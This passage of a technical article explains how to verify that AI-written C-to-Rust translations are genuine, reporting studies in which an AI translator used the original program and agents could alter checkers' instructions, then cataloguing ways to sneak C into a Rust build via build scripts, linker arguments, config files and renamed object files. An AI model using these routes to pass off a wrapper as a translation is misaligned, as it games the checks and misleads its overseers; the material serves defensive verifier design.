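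The first attempt shows that an AI translator will sometimes try to use the original program, even when another agent's job includes catching cheats. The second shows that when AI agents do the checking, other agents shouldn't be able to change their instructions. A build that fails whenever C is present avoids this weakness, as long as the translating agents can't edit its settings.

In its normal runs, Reboot translated all six interpreters in the study, including pocketpy, without unsafe blocks. The translations passed all the tests that the agents had been given, but only 62% to 92% of the tests that Wang and colleagues had kept hidden. These lower scores suggest that the translations were not just wrappers around the C code, because the expected answers came from the original C programs and a complete wrapper would have passed nearly all the tests.

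Security bugs provide similar evidence. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, had Reboot translate it to Rust, and ran the known attacks on both versions. In the C version, the attacks caused memory errors such as buffer overflows and uses of freed memory. In the Rust version, none of them corrupted memory, although some still crashed the program in other ways. A wrapper around the C would normally have kept these bugs. Running known attacks is therefore one of the few ways that running a program can help tell a translation from a wrapper, but it requires a C program with known memory bugs, and a partial wrapper could still pass.

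*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ACToR (not to be confused with Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR), a system that pairs a translating agent with a second agent that searches for inputs on which the Rust and C programs behave differently. On 63 command-line programs, its translations passed more than 90% of tests on average. Li and colleagues then reviewed the final translations by hand and found no constructs meant to bypass the checks.

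That result is reassuring, but the conditions made cheating difficult and gave the agents less reason to try it. ACToR rejected any translation with unsafe code, and its agents couldn't edit the build scripts. The programs averaged only 473 lines, so an honest translation was usually feasible. Wang and colleagues saw their agent use the original binary on a program almost 50 times as long, after they removed the method that had made the task manageable. The two studies had different designs, so they can't establish that difficulty was the reason, but it would be risky to assume that agents won't cheat on large programs because they didn't on small ones.

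Neither study reports a Rust build script that compiled the original C. Salle and colleagues found agents that built copied source code, but the agents' task was to rebuild programs from scratch, not to translate C into Rust. So nobody has measured how often AI translators submit this kind of wrapper. Someone could get a first estimate by deleting every C file, object file and native archive from a large set of AI-written translations and counting how many no longer build.

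## Build scripts, the cc crate and the links key

A build script is the usual way to get C code into a Rust program. Cargo doesn't warn about a script that compiles `adler32.c`, because compiling C is a normal use of build scripts.

### How Cargo finds and runs a build script

Cargo treats a file named `build.rs` next to the manifest as the build script, even if the manifest doesn't mention it. According to Rust's manifest reference, the manifest's `build` field can name a different file, so a verifier that searches only for `build.rs` will miss some scripts.

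Cargo compiles the script along with any packages listed under `[build-dependencies]` in the manifest, which are separate from the package's ordinary dependencies. If a script uses a library to compile C, the finished program includes the compiled C but not the library.

Cargo then runs the script in the package's source folder and passes it information through environment variables. `OUT_DIR` is the folder for the script's output, `TARGET` is the platform the program is built for, and `OPT_LEVEL` is the optimisation level. If the script exits with an error code, the build stops.

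Nothing else limits the script, which has all the permissions of the person or process that ran Cargo. Rust's *Explore sandboxed build scripts*, a project goal from 2024, says that scripts can do "literally anything", including make network requests and run other programs. Scripts are supposed to write only inside `OUT_DIR`, but this is mostly a convention. According to Rust's *Build Script Examples*, Cargo enforces it when someone packages a crate for publication, which a verifier has no reason to do. So deleting the C files from a submission isn't enough if the script can download them again or find another copy on the machine.

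A verifier also needs to be careful about when it first runs Cargo on a submission, because even `cargo check`, which looks for errors without producing a program, has to run the project's macros and build scripts first. In *Build Security*, an April 2026 discussion on Rust's developer forum, one participant pointed out that opening a project in an editor can run this code, because the editor may call `cargo check` in the background. Any check that compiles the submission, even partly, should happen on an isolated machine.

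### The lines that a script prints

Cargo treats each printed line that starts with `cargo::` as an instruction and ignores the rest. These are the instructions that matter most here, as Rust's guide to build scripts defines them:

| Printed line | What Cargo does |
|---|---|
| `cargo::rustc-link-lib=[KIND[:MODIFIERS]=]NAME[:RENAME]` | Passes `-l` to rustc, which links a library |
| `cargo::rustc-link-search=[KIND=]PATH` | Passes `-L` to rustc, which adds a folder to search for libraries |
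| `cargo::rustc-flags=FLAGS` | Passes several `-l` and `-L` flags at once, and no others |
| `cargo::rustc-link-arg=FLAG` | Passes a flag through rustc to the linker |
| `cargo::rustc-cfg=KEY[="VALUE"]` | Turns on a condition that the source code can test |
| `cargo::rustc-env=VAR=VALUE` | Sets an environment variable while rustc compiles the package |

The parts in square brackets are optional. For `rustc-link-lib`, the kind can be `static`, `dylib` (a dynamic library, which the program loads when it starts) or `framework` (a library format on Apple systems). For `rustc-link-search`, the kind can be `native`, `dependency`, `crate`, `framework` or `all`, depending on what rustc should look for in the folder.

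To link the C version of Adler-32, a script needs to print two lines, with the real path in place of the one here:

```text
cargo::rustc-link-search=native=/path/to/OUT_DIR
cargo::rustc-link-lib=static=adler32
```

On Linux, these make rustc look in the folder for a static archive called `libadler32.a`. Cargo passes the `-l` flag only to the package's library, if it has one. In the `checksum` package, the library would therefore include the C code, and the program would get it through the library.

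Searching for these lines as text is unreliable. Cargo also accepts an older form with a single colon, such as `cargo:rustc-link-lib=static=adler32`, and either form can use `rustc-flags` instead of `rustc-link-lib`. The script's source may not contain the full line, because a library it calls can print it.

It is better to look at the instructions Cargo received. Cargo saves each script's output in the `target` directory and, with the `-vv` option, also shows it as the script runs. If the verifier asks for messages in JSON, Cargo can report the instructions as structured data. Rust's *custom_build.rs*, the Cargo source file for running these scripts, shows that this report lists the libraries, search folders, conditions and environment variables from each script, after Cargo has sorted out the different spellings. But the report leaves out linker arguments, which can also add an archive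 to the program, so an empty list of libraries doesn't prove that the script linked nothing.

A library's name doesn't establish which file the linker used. Cargo orders the library search path so that folders inside the build script's `OUT_DIR` come before folders elsewhere on the system. This helps when a package builds its own copy of a library and an older copy is already installed. But a verifier that allows a library called `z`, expecting the system's zlib, could be allowing a different archive with the same name, so it has to check the folder as well as the name.

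An instruction to link a library also doesn't prove that the library's code is in the program. Linkers often work lazily, according to a guide to packaging C libraries on kornel.ski, and may not detect a problem in a library until Rust code uses it. A link instruction is a good reason to reject a submission under a strict rule, but determining whether the C code computes the answers requires further checks.

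The other instructions can mislead someone who reads only the submitted source. `rustc-cfg` can select one of two versions of a function. The `openssl` crate uses it legitimately to include some functions only if the installed OpenSSL library is new enough. A checksum package could use it to choose between a Rust and a C version, and a reviewer would need the script's output to know which one rustc compiled.

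Build scripts can also write Rust source. One of Rust's examples creates `hello.rs` in `OUT_DIR`, and the program then includes that file like handwritten code. A verifier that scans the source for foreign declarations or unsafe code has to scan these generated files too.

### Compiling Adler-32 with the cc crate

Most packages that compile C use a library called cc. According to Rustmax's *Crate cc*, a copy of the library's documentation, it calls the platform's usual compiler and turns the result into a static archive. It doesn't contain a compiler itself. It also handles C++, assembly and CUDA (code for Nvidia graphics chips).

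For the `checksum` package, the manifest needs one extra entry:

```toml
[build-dependencies]
cc = "1.0"
```

The whole build script is short:

```rust
fn main() {
    cc::Build::new()
        .file("src/adler32.c")
        .compile("adler32");
}
```

When Cargo runs this, the cc crate first looks for a compiler. It checks the environment variable `CC` and its platform-specific variants, and otherwise uses a default, which is `cc` on Linux. It chooses compiler flags to suit `TARGET` and `OPT_LEVEL`, compiles `adler32.c` to an object file in `OUT_DIR`, and runs the archiver `ar` to put the object file into `libadler32.a`. Finally, it prints instructions equivalent to the two lines above.

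The Rust source still needs a foreign declaration and a function that calls it, but it doesn't have to name a library. According to a comment in Rust's own example, the source has no `#[link]` attribute because the build script names the library instead. A scan for link attributes would therefore find nothing in the most common kind of wrapper.

### The same build without the cc crate

Since the cc crate is so widely used, it might seem reasonable to reject any submission that depends on it. But the crate only saves work. Rust's examples first compile a C file without it, and with the file names changed to suit Adler-32, the script looks like this:

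```rust
use std::{env, process::Command};

fn main() {
    let out = env::var("OUT_DIR").unwrap();
    Command::new("gcc")
        .args(["src/adler32.c", "-c", "-fPIC", "-o"])
        .arg(format!("{out}/adler32.o"))
        .status().unwrap();
    Command::new("ar")
        .args(["crus", "libadler32.a", "adler32.o"])
        .current_dir(&out)
        .status().unwrap();
    println!("cargo::rustc-link-search=native={out}");
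    println!("cargo::rustc-link-lib=static=adler32");
}
```

This uses only the standard library, so the manifest has no build dependencies. The documentation discourages it because it isn't portable. Windows machines rarely have `gcc`, and the script would produce code for the wrong processor if someone built for a phone. These drawbacks don't matter for a submission that only has to build on one verifier's Linux machine.

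Banning more crates by name wouldn't keep all native C code out of a build. The `cmake` crate runs a C project's own build system, and a package could include a copy of the `cc` crate's source under another name. A build script that unpacks a prebuilt archive doesn't need a compiler or any of these crates.

Setting the environment variable `CC_FORCE_DISABLE` stops the cc crate from running any commands. The variable exists for other build systems that compile all the C themselves. A verifier could set it to catch the short script above, but it wouldn't affect the script that calls `gcc` directly. The crate's documentation also mentions that, even with the variable set, a script can get the compiler command from the crate and then run that command directly.

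### The links key

Package authors can declare in the manifest that their package links to a native library:

```toml
[package]
name = "checksum"
version = "0.1.0"
links = "adler32"
```

The guide on kornel.ski calls the `links` key purely informational. The key doesn't link anything, so the build script still has to find or compile the library and print the link instructions. The `links` keys therefore may not give a verifier a reliable list of the C libraries in the build.

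The `links` key has two uses. The first is to prevent duplicate libraries. Cargo refuses to build a program if two of its packages have the same `links` value. Without this check, two packages could each bring their own copy of zlib, and the linker would find two definitions of the same functions.

The `links` key also lets build scripts pass information to each other. If the script of the package above printed `cargo::metadata=include=/some/folder`, Cargo would set the variable `DEP_ADLER32_INCLUDE` to that folder, but only for the build scripts of packages that depend directly on that package. The `libz-sys` package uses this to share the location of zlib's header files, so that other packages can compile C code that uses zlib.

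A package with a `links` key must have a build script, but a package with a build script doesn't need a `links` key. The design proposal for the current system, which dates from before Rust 1.0 and is reproduced by Rustmax, allows a script without the key because many scripts only generate Rust code. But Cargo doesn't check what the script does. Neither of the build scripts above needs the key, and the manifests in Rust's own examples of compiling `hello.c` don't have it. So a package without a `links` key may still contain C.

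Legitimate packages may have even less reason to use the `links` key in a future version of Cargo. *Unstable Features*, Rust's list of experimental Cargo features, includes one that lets any build script pass on metadata, with or without the key. It currently works only in nightly builds, the experimental versions of Rust released daily.

### Replacing the script of a package with a links key

A Cargo configuration file can replace the build script of any package that has a `links` key. For the manifest above, on 64-bit Linux, the setting could be:

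```toml
[target.x86_64-unknown-linux-gnu.adler32]
rustc-link-lib = ["static=adler32"]
rustc-link-search = ["/path/to/library"]
```

Cargo then uses the values in the file as if the script had printed them, and doesn't compile or run the script. The feature is for people who already have a suitable copy of a library and don't want the package to search for one or build it.

A verifier could use the same setting for a dependency it allows. If a submission may use zlib, for example, the verifier can supply its own copy and skip the script that would normally find or build it. But this can't be a general defence against wrappers, because it doesn't affect packages without a `links` key.

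The submission can also contain such a setting in its own `.cargo` folder. The setting then links a precompiled archive, and the build script that the verifier has read or sandboxed never runs. The verifier can prevent this by ignoring the submission's configuration files, or by rejecting every package that has a build script, since the setting works only for those packages.

### Procedural macros also run during the build

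A procedural macro is a function that takes Rust code and returns new Rust code at compile time. Many programs use procedural macros to generate repetitive code, such as the code that converts a data structure to JSON.

Procedural macros run with the same access to files as the compiler, and Rust's *Procedural Macros* warns that they raise the same security concerns as build scripts. But they don't need a `build.rs`, so a ban on build scripts doesn't block them. A procedural macro has to be in a separate crate from the code that uses it, with `proc-macro = true` in its manifest. That crate could be a dependency or a second package in the submission.

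Cargo reads printed instructions only from build scripts, so a macro is a less direct way to link a C library. But the code a macro returns can contain anything a source file can, including foreign declarations, link attributes and assembly. A verifier that checks only the submitted files will miss this code. The `cargo expand` tool shows the source after the macros have run, although a participant in *Build Security* warned that a malicious macro might detect the tool and return something harmless.

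In the same discussion, people considered limiting macros to the parts of Rust's standard library that can't open files or start processes. Others replied that a macro could declare the operating system's functions as foreign functions and call them directly. Someone later suggested also banning foreign declarations, link attributes and assembly in macro crates. Even a ban on all unsafe code would leave some ways around the restrictions, because the compiler has known bugs that let safe code break memory safety.

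For a C translation, the simplest rule is to allow no procedural macros except a few well-known ones. Most translations could do without them. The main drawback is that programs with complicated command-line options or data formats would need more handwritten code.

### Setting build = false

The manifest line `build = false` stops Cargo from looking for a `build.rs`. If a verifier adds it to the `checksum` package, Cargo doesn't run either of the scripts above, so nothing compiles `adler32.c`. When Cargo builds the program, the linker can't find a definition of `adler32`, and the build fails. Building only the library might still succeed, so the test has to link a complete program.

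The verifier has to write this line itself, or at least check it after the submitter's last change, because otherwise the submitter can set the field to something else. It has to do this in every package of the submission, since the setting affects only one manifest and a submission can consist of several packages that depend on each other. A package with a `links` key must have a build script, so Cargo rejects the line there and the package fails before any compiling starts.

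Build scripts in outside dependencies still run under this ban. It also leaves procedural macros, link attributes, assembly and the submission's configuration files untouched.

Genuine translations lose very little without build scripts. Their main legitimate use in a translated program is likely to be generating Rust code, such as a lookup table or a parser. The submitter can run the generator beforehand and include the finished Rust file, which also makes the code easier to inspect. The guide on kornel.ski suggests the same for automatically generated declarations of C functions, if the C library's interface is stable.

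For unfinished translations that still need their C code, such as the intermediate ones IDEAS produces, the verifier can apply the ban only to the packages that are supposed to be finished.

### Rejecting every package that has a build script

To cover dependencies too, a verifier can run `cargo metadata`, which describes all the packages in a project without building them. According to Rustmax's *cargo metadata*, the command labels each build script `custom-build`, whatever its file name, and each procedural macro library `proc-macro`. If the verifier rejects both labels, the only submitted code that Cargo is documented to run during a normal build is programs named in configuration files.

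Blocking build scripts doesn't remove all the ways to link C. Native code could still enter the build through a link attribute in a source file or a linker argument in a configuration file.

This is also much more disruptive than `build = false`. Many packages without C code have build scripts, often just to detect the compiler version. One example is `anyhow`, a popular error-handling library. The 2024 project goal estimates that half of Rust's package ecosystem would collapse if build scripts disappeared without a replacement. Small command-line programs often need no outside packages and would be unaffected, but a translation of a large networked program might need dozens.

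A verifier that uses `cargo metadata` can also reject a package that the build wouldn't use, because the output includes packages for other platforms and for development by default. The nightly version of Cargo has a more precise option, `--unit-graph`, which lists every step of a particular build without running it. According to Rust's list of experimental features, each run of a build script appears as a step labelled `run-custom-build`.

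Nightly Rust creates another problem because its experimental metabuild feature lets Cargo write the build script from a list in the manifest, which leaves no script file to find or delete. A verifier that needs nightly Rust should turn off the experimental features it doesn't use with `-Zallow-features`. Metabuild isn't available in stable Rust.

A list of allowed build scripts is a reasonable compromise. The opening post of *Build Security* proposed a manifest setting that would make the build fail if a package had a build script and wasn't on the list. Other participants pointed out that a new version of a trusted package might come with a different script, so listing the package's name isn't enough. They also noted that pinning the contents of `build.rs` doesn't pin the packages the script uses.

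A verifier that controls the whole build can manage both difficulties. It can record the exact version and checksum of each package it has reviewed, including build dependencies, and reject any others. Reviewing each new package takes work, but the build scripts are usually short.

### Running build scripts in a sandbox

A sandbox limits what a program can do, for instance by blocking the network or making most files read-only. This helps protect the verifier's machine, but most sandboxes wouldn't keep C code out of a submission.

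For example, the script that compiles Adler-32 reads a C file from its own package, starts a compiler, writes to `OUT_DIR` and prints two lines. It doesn't need the network or any private files. It could follow all the rules that one participant in *Build Security* proposed: no network, no access to hidden files, and no writing outside the `target` directory.

The Rust project has no plans for its sandbox to prevent this. Its 2024 goal requires `-sys` packages, which link to C libraries, to still build inside the sandbox, because finding and building such libraries is the main use of build scripts. But the design does block scripts from starting other programs without permission. If the verifier refused permission, neither script above could call the C compiler.

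But a build script can unpack a precompiled archive without starting another program. It only has to read a file, write a file and print some lines. A script that generates a lookup table in Rust does the same, so permissions that allow one also allow the other.

A verifier that allows generated code should therefore also check the build script's output. It could accept a sandboxed script only if the script gives no instructions about libraries, search folders or linker arguments, and then inspect any Rust code the script wrote. This would allow most code generators and compiler-version checks but still reject packages that need a system C library, unless the verifier made an exception for that library.

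The submitted program may not need a build script. For most translation tasks, setting `build = false` in the submission and allowing only a short list of build scripts in its dependencies would be simpler than these measures. A sandbox around the whole build is still worth having, because the compiler, the macros and the finished program also run untrusted code or process untrusted files.

### Rust's plans for build scripts

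As of late 2026, Cargo has no stable or experimental setting that turns off build scripts in all packages at once, though participants in the April discussion asked for one.

The Rust project has been looking at sandboxes for longer. In its 2024 goal, it planned a prototype by August of that year and a way to set permissions for each package by December. Weihang Lo, the Cargo maintainer in charge, intended to try WebAssembly and Cackle, a tool that restricts what packages can do. The long-term aim was to make sandboxed scripts the default.

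Those hopes had shrunk by the start of 2026. At a Cargo team meeting on 20 January, Lo said that choosing a system such as WebAssembly might not be viable yet (Rust, 2026). He proposed a smaller change, a setting that would make Cargo start build scripts through another program, which could sandbox them. Another member doubted that Cargo would ever include a sandbox in its stable version, partly because different packages need different permissions. This member wanted to move away from build scripts and procedural macros altogether, and worried that people would get too excited about an experiment.

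Nightly Cargo now has such a setting, called `host.runner`. Turning it on takes two experimental options and a line in the configuration file, and the user has to supply the sandbox. A verifier could use it to run each script under bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing program, or to record what each script prints. The setting doesn't apply to procedural macros, because rustc loads them into its own process instead of starting them as separate programs. The verifier would have to sandbox rustc itself to contain them.

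Opinion on sandboxing was still divided in April. One participant in *Build Security* said that the Rust project had already accepted it in principle and only lacked people to build it. Another replied that they were not yet convinced, because sandboxing would take a huge effort and do nothing about malicious code in the finished program. A third considered it hopeless for build scripts, which have to search the system and link whatever they find, and preferred to have people review the scripts and to sandbox only the macros.

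Later in *Build Security*, a participant described early work on allowlists for build scripts and macros. Package authors might also be able to mark a script as optional, so that fewer scripts would need approval. An allowlist would be more useful than a sandbox for keeping C out of translations, since it controls which scripts run. The same participant had heard from Rust's security experts that they don't want to treat the compiler as a barrier against untrusted code. A verifier should therefore keep its hidden tests and final decision on a different machine from the build, which a malicious submission could take over.

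## Link attributes, linker arguments and precompiled object files

A submitter can also compile `adler32.c` beforehand and submit the machine code, either as an object file (`adler32.o`) or in a static archive (`libadler32.a`). The verifier's build then compiles no C. Banning build scripts doesn't stop this, because an attribute in the Rust source or an argument in a configuration file can direct the linker to the file.

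### The link attribute

The foreign declaration of `adler32` can name the library that defines the function:

```rust
#[link(name = "adler32", kind = "static")]
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn adler32(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32;
}
```

The kind in a `#[link]` attribute can be `static`, `dylib` or `framework`, as in a build script's `rustc-link-lib` instruction. Rust's *External blocks* gives `dylib` as the default. A fourth kind, `raw-dylib`, works only on Windows, where rustc generates a small helper library for the linker that would otherwise have to be supplied separately.

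The `kind` in a link attribute is only a rough guide to what ends up in the program. An attribute that doesn't mention `static` can still put C inside the program, because a Linux linker normally uses a static archive if it can't find a dynamic library of the same name.

The attribute also accepts modifiers, which a plus or minus sign turns on or off:

- `bundle` is on by default for static libraries. When rustc builds a library crate, it packs the C object files into the rlib. The linker later receives `libchecksum.rlib` and no separate C archive, so a list of the linker's input files may not mention `libadler32.a`. With `-bundle`, rustc records only the library's name and looks for the file at the final link.
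- `whole-archive` makes the linker keep every object file in an archive. Normally it takes only those that define a missing symbol. *RFC 2951*, the design proposal for these modifiers, introduced this one for object files that look unused but have some effect.
- `verbatim` turns off the usual naming rules. On Linux, the name `adler32` normally means `libadler32.a` or `libadler32.so`. With `+verbatim`, the name `table.dat` means a file called exactly that.

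A verifier that scans for this attribute should check every foreign block, including empty ones. Rust accepts the attribute on an empty block, where it can supply the library for declarations elsewhere in the program, including those in other crates.

### Where the library comes from

The `#[link]` attribute has no field for the library's folder. When rustc packs a static archive into a library crate, it searches the folders passed with `-L`, and the build fails if the archive isn't there. In most other cases, rustc passes the library name and those folders to the linker, which also searches system folders such as `/usr/lib`.

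An archive inside the submission therefore usually needs an `-L` option from a build script or a configuration file. The option can come from a different package than the one with the attribute. According to a reply in *Linking native C libraries*, the linker gets the flags from all build scripts together.

An attribute might find a submitted archive even without `-L`. *RFC 2951* proposed `verbatim` partly for libraries at a particular path. According to Rust's *Command-line Arguments*, linkers don't usually accept an absolute path in this form, but a relative path or an unusual linker might still work. Deleting the archive is safer than working out which cases succeed.

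A library that is already on the build machine doesn't need `-L`. Zlib has its own `adler32` function, which takes the checksum so far as an extra first argument. If zlib's development files are on the machine, a submission can declare that function, add `#[link(name = "z")]` and get its checksum from C. The submission then contains no C, binary files or configuration files.

### Passing arguments to the linker

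Several of rustc's command-line options can bring in precompiled code:

| Option | What it does |
|---|---|
| `-l static=adler32` | Links a library by name, as the attribute does |
| `-L native=/path/to/folder` | Adds a folder to search for native libraries |
| `-C link-arg=/path/to/adler32.o` | Passes one argument to the linker, in this case an object file |
| `-C link-args="..."` | Passes several arguments, separated by spaces |
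| `--extern name=/path/to/libname.rlib` | Makes a precompiled Rust library available to the source code |

The `-l` option can also override an attribute's kind or change which library it links. For example, `-l z:adler32` makes an attribute that names `z` link `adler32` instead.

The `--extern` option matters because an rlib can contain bundled C. A precompiled rlib could offer a safe function that calls `adler32` internally, so the submitted source would contain no foreign declaration. The rlib would have to be compiled with the same version of rustc that builds the submission, and a submitter often knows that version.

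On stable Rust, a manifest can't set any of these options. If the verifier writes the build command, the options have to come from a build script or a configuration file. Searching those files for `link-arg` isn't reliable, because rustc also accepts `@path`, which tells it to read more options from another file.

According to Rust's guide to build scripts, the instruction `cargo::rustc-link-arg` passes arguments to the linker for programs, tests, examples, benchmarks and `cdylib` libraries, which are dynamic libraries that C programs can load. More specific forms apply to only one of these groups, such as `rustc-link-arg-bin=NAME=FLAG` for a single program and `rustc-link-arg-tests` for tests. A package could therefore link the C code into its tests but not into the program that users install, so the verifier should inspect the same file that it tests.

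### When the linker is a C compiler

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, rustc runs the linker through the C compiler, which is called the driver in this role. Linker arguments therefore reach the driver first, and a flag meant for the linker itself needs the prefix `-Wl,`.

GCC decides what to do with each file from the end of its name. According to GCC's *Options Controlling the Kind of Output*, it compiles a `.c` file, assembles a `.s` file, and sends any file with an unfamiliar ending straight to the linker as an object file. A "linker" argument can therefore compile C, as this configuration file does:

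```toml
[target.x86_64-unknown-linux-gnu]
rustflags = ["-Clink-arg=/path/to/adler32.c"]
```

Rustc adds the path to its linking command. By GCC's rules, the driver then compiles the C file and links the result with the Rust object files. This needs no build script, `cc` crate or precompiled file. The C file doesn't need a `.c` extension either, because the option `-x c` makes GCC treat the files after it as C.

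Other driver options can run programs on the build machine. `-wrapper` makes GCC start each internal tool through a program the user names, and `-fplugin` makes the compiler load a plugin. A verifier that allows submitted linker arguments should therefore treat them as code.

Not every target uses a C compiler for linking. These are the defaults for the main ones as of Rust 1.100.1, released in November 2026:

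| Target | What rustc starts | Actual linker |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit x86 Linux with the GNU C library | `cc` | Rust's copy of LLD |
| 64-bit ARM Linux with the GNU C library | `cc` | The system's default, usually GNU ld |
| macOS | `cc` | Apple's linker |
| Windows with Microsoft's tools | `link.exe` | `link.exe` |
| Windows with GNU tools | GCC | GNU ld |
| WebAssembly without an operating system | LLD | LLD |

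The first row is the newest and dates from the change Rakic announced in 2025. Releasebot's *Rust Release Notes* (2026), a collection of official announcements, shows no further changes to the default in versions 1.98 to 1.100.

Even the first row is only a default. rustc passes `-fuse-ld=lld` to the driver to select LLD, and retries without the flag if an old GCC rejects it. According to Rust's list of code generation options, a user's `-fuse-ld` flag comes later in the command and generally overrides the one from rustc. A submission that controls the linker arguments can therefore also choose the linker.

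A verifier could avoid the driver by making rustc start a linker directly. The C file in the example would then not compile. *Implicit Linker Scripts* explains that GNU ld tries to read a file it doesn't recognize as a linker script, a text file of linking commands, and reports an error if that fails. But the verifier would have to supply the system-library flags that `cc` normally adds, and `adler32.o` would still link. Controlling the arguments is less work and also keeps out the object file.

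Recording the linker's arguments also helps. With `-Clink-arg=-v`, GCC prints the commands it runs. Older versions of rustc hid this output when linking succeeded, but version 1.97 shows it by default as a `linker_messages` warning (Rust, 2026). The submission's manifest can silence that warning, and the usual setting that turns all warnings into errors doesn't cover it. A more dependable method is for the verifier to use its own short script as the linker. The script saves its arguments, rejects any unexpected file and then calls `cc`.

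### Which configuration files Cargo reads

Suppose the verifier copies the submission to `/work/checksum` and runs Cargo there. Cargo looks for configuration files in this order, with the highest priority first:

1. `/work/checksum/.cargo/config.toml`
2. `/work/.cargo/config.toml`
3. `/.cargo/config.toml`
4. `config.toml` in Cargo's home folder, usually `~/.cargo`

Cargo starts its search for configuration files in the folder where it is run, which isn't necessarily the folder with the manifest. If the verifier runs Cargo at the top of a project with several packages, Cargo ignores configuration files inside the individual packages. If the verifier runs it inside one of those packages, Cargo reads that package's file too. The same submission can therefore build differently depending on where the command runs.

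The verifier can use this rule to keep the submission's files off the search path by running Cargo from an empty folder outside the submission and giving the manifest's location with `--manifest-path`. Deleting every `.cargo` folder from the submission has the same effect and is harder to undo by accident. If an AI agent worked on the same machine, it could also have changed the file in the home folder. Using a fresh home folder solves this.

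Removing only the dangerous lines from the submitted files is less reliable, because a file can use the `include` key to load other files with any name ending in `.toml`. Cargo loads the included files first, then applies the main file's own values on top.

The verifier also can't cancel a submitted list of flags by supplying an empty one. When several files contain the same list, Cargo joins the lists, with the higher-priority items at the end. The `--config` command-line option follows the same rule, so passing `build.rustflags` this way adds to the submitted list.

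Rustup, the tool that installs Rust, reads its own configuration file, `rust-toolchain.toml`, which is separate from Cargo's. This file can select a different compiler version or even a compiler in a local folder. Naming the version in the command, as in `cargo +1.100.1 build`, overrides the file.

### Whether RUSTFLAGS replaces a submitted file

Many build systems set an environment variable called `RUSTFLAGS` to control the compiler. It does replace compiler flags in a submitted configuration file. Rust's configuration guide lists four sources of extra flags, and Cargo uses only the first one it finds:

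1. The environment variable `CARGO_ENCODED_RUSTFLAGS`
2. The environment variable `RUSTFLAGS`
3. All matching `rustflags` entries under `target` in the configuration, joined together
4. The `build.rustflags` entry in the configuration

If the verifier sets `RUSTFLAGS`, Cargo stops at the second source and ignores the `-Clink-arg` in the example above, so the linker doesn't receive `adler32.c` and the build fails.

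A similar variable, `CARGO_BUILD_RUSTFLAGS`, sets only `build.rustflags`. Cargo checks that source last, so a submitted `target` entry still takes priority.

But `RUSTFLAGS` replaces only flags, and a configuration file can change the build in other ways:

| Submitted setting | Does `RUSTFLAGS` replace it? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| `rustflags` under `build` or `target` | Yes | Pass `adler32.o` to the linker |
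| `linker` | No | Replace the linker with a script that adds the C |
| `rustc`, `rustc-wrapper`, `rustc-workspace-wrapper` | No | Replace the compiler, or start it through another program that adds flags |
| Settings for a package with a `links` key | No | Link an archive in place of the build script's output |
| `[env]` | No | Set variables for rustc and the programs it starts |
| `paths`, `[patch]`, `[source]` | No | Replace a dependency with a different copy |
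| `runner` | No | Start another program in place of the tested one |

The `[env]` row can matter even without compiler flags. GCC takes extra library folders from the `LIBRARY_PATH` environment variable. A submitted file could point this variable at a folder containing `libadler32.a`, and a link attribute could name the library.

Environment variables can also override some of these settings. For example, `CARGO_TARGET_X86_64_UNKNOWN_LINUX_GNU_LINKER` overrides the linker set in a submitted file, even if the file sets it through a condition such as "any Linux system", because Cargo uses the setting for an exact target over a conditional one. But the variable affects only that target, and the file's `build.target` setting could choose another. The verifier should therefore name the target in the command, which overrides `build.target`.

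A build command with a fixed linker and flags could look like this:

```sh
cd /verifier/empty
env -u CARGO_ENCODED_RUSTFLAGS \
  CARGO_HOME=/verifier/cargo-home \
  RUSTFLAGS="-Clink-arg=-v" \
  CARGO_TARGET_X86_64_UNKNOWN_LINUX_GNU_LINKER=/usr/bin/cc \
  cargo +1.100.1 build \
  --target x86_64-unknown-linux-gnu \
  --manifest-path /work/checksum/Cargo.toml
```

The first option removes the only variable that takes precedence over `RUSTFLAGS`. Naming the target also stops Cargo from applying `RUSTFLAGS` to build scripts and procedural macros. This is usually convenient, but it means that if a verifier uses `RUSTFLAGS` to ban something, the ban doesn't cover them.

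This command still doesn't block linker arguments from build scripts. Cargo adds those separately, and `RUSTFLAGS` has no effect on them.

The verifier can ignore configuration files with little effect on honest translations, because most ordinary command-line programs build without one. The most likely exceptions are programs for unusual hardware, which may need a special linker, and projects that keep copies of their dependencies in a local folder and use `[source]` to find them. The verifier can write the necessary settings for these itself.

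### Precompiled files in the source tree

A search for `.c` files misses `adler32.o`, and adding `.o` and `.a` to the search doesn't help much because, according to GCC's *Options for Linking*, the linker identifies object files and libraries by their contents. If `adler32.o` is renamed to `table.dat` and passed as a linker argument, it links as before. With the `verbatim` modifier, a link attribute can likewise link a renamed archive.

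The first few bytes of a file are better evidence. On Linux, object files begin with the byte 0x7F and the letters `ELF`, and static archives begin with `!<arch>`. But a list of such signatures can easily be incomplete. According to *LD*, the GNU Binutils manual for GNU ld, the linker can read object files in many formats. LLD also accepts LLVM intermediate-language files, which clang can produce from C.

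Linker scripts are a further complication because a plain-text script can contain an `INPUT` command that names other files to link. A harmless-looking script could therefore bring in an object file from elsewhere on the machine.

Defining what a submission may contain is easier. A strict verifier could accept only Rust source, manifests, the lock file that records dependency versions, and text data, and require all of it to be valid UTF-8. Rust source has to be UTF-8 anyway. Compiled code for common processors almost always contains byte sequences that UTF-8 forbids, so the verifier would reject `adler32.o` even if it were renamed. C source and linker scripts would pass the UTF-8 check, so this rule must be combined with control of the linker arguments.

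Some legitimate packages contain binary files, such as images or compressed samples for tests. The verifier can leave these out of the copy it builds and put them back when the tests run. This doesn't work if the program includes a file's bytes at compile time.

### Bytes that the program only stores

Rust's `include_bytes!` macro copies a file into the program as data:

```rust
static TABLE: &[u8] = include_bytes!("table.dat");
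```

Programs embed fonts, dictionaries and lookup tables this way. If `table.dat` is really `adler32.o`, the finished program contains the compiled C but can't run it. The linker treats the bytes as data and doesn't look for symbols in them, so a call to `adler32` would still fail to link.

The C runs only if something executes those bytes. The program could write an embedded executable to disk and start it as a separate process, which needs no unsafe code. It could also write out a dynamic library and load it, or copy machine code into executable memory and jump to it, but both need unsafe code somewhere. Another option is to include C compiled to WebAssembly and run it in an interpreter written in Rust. The processor would then execute only the interpreter's code, but the tested behaviour would still come from compiled C, so the submission would be a wrapper.

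A ban on binary files excludes `table.dat` but not the same bytes written as a list of numbers in a Rust source file. Large tables of numbers are common in legitimate code, including checksum code, so rejecting all of them would reject many good translations. An unexplained table is a reason to check how the program uses it.

### Testing the bans on Adler-32

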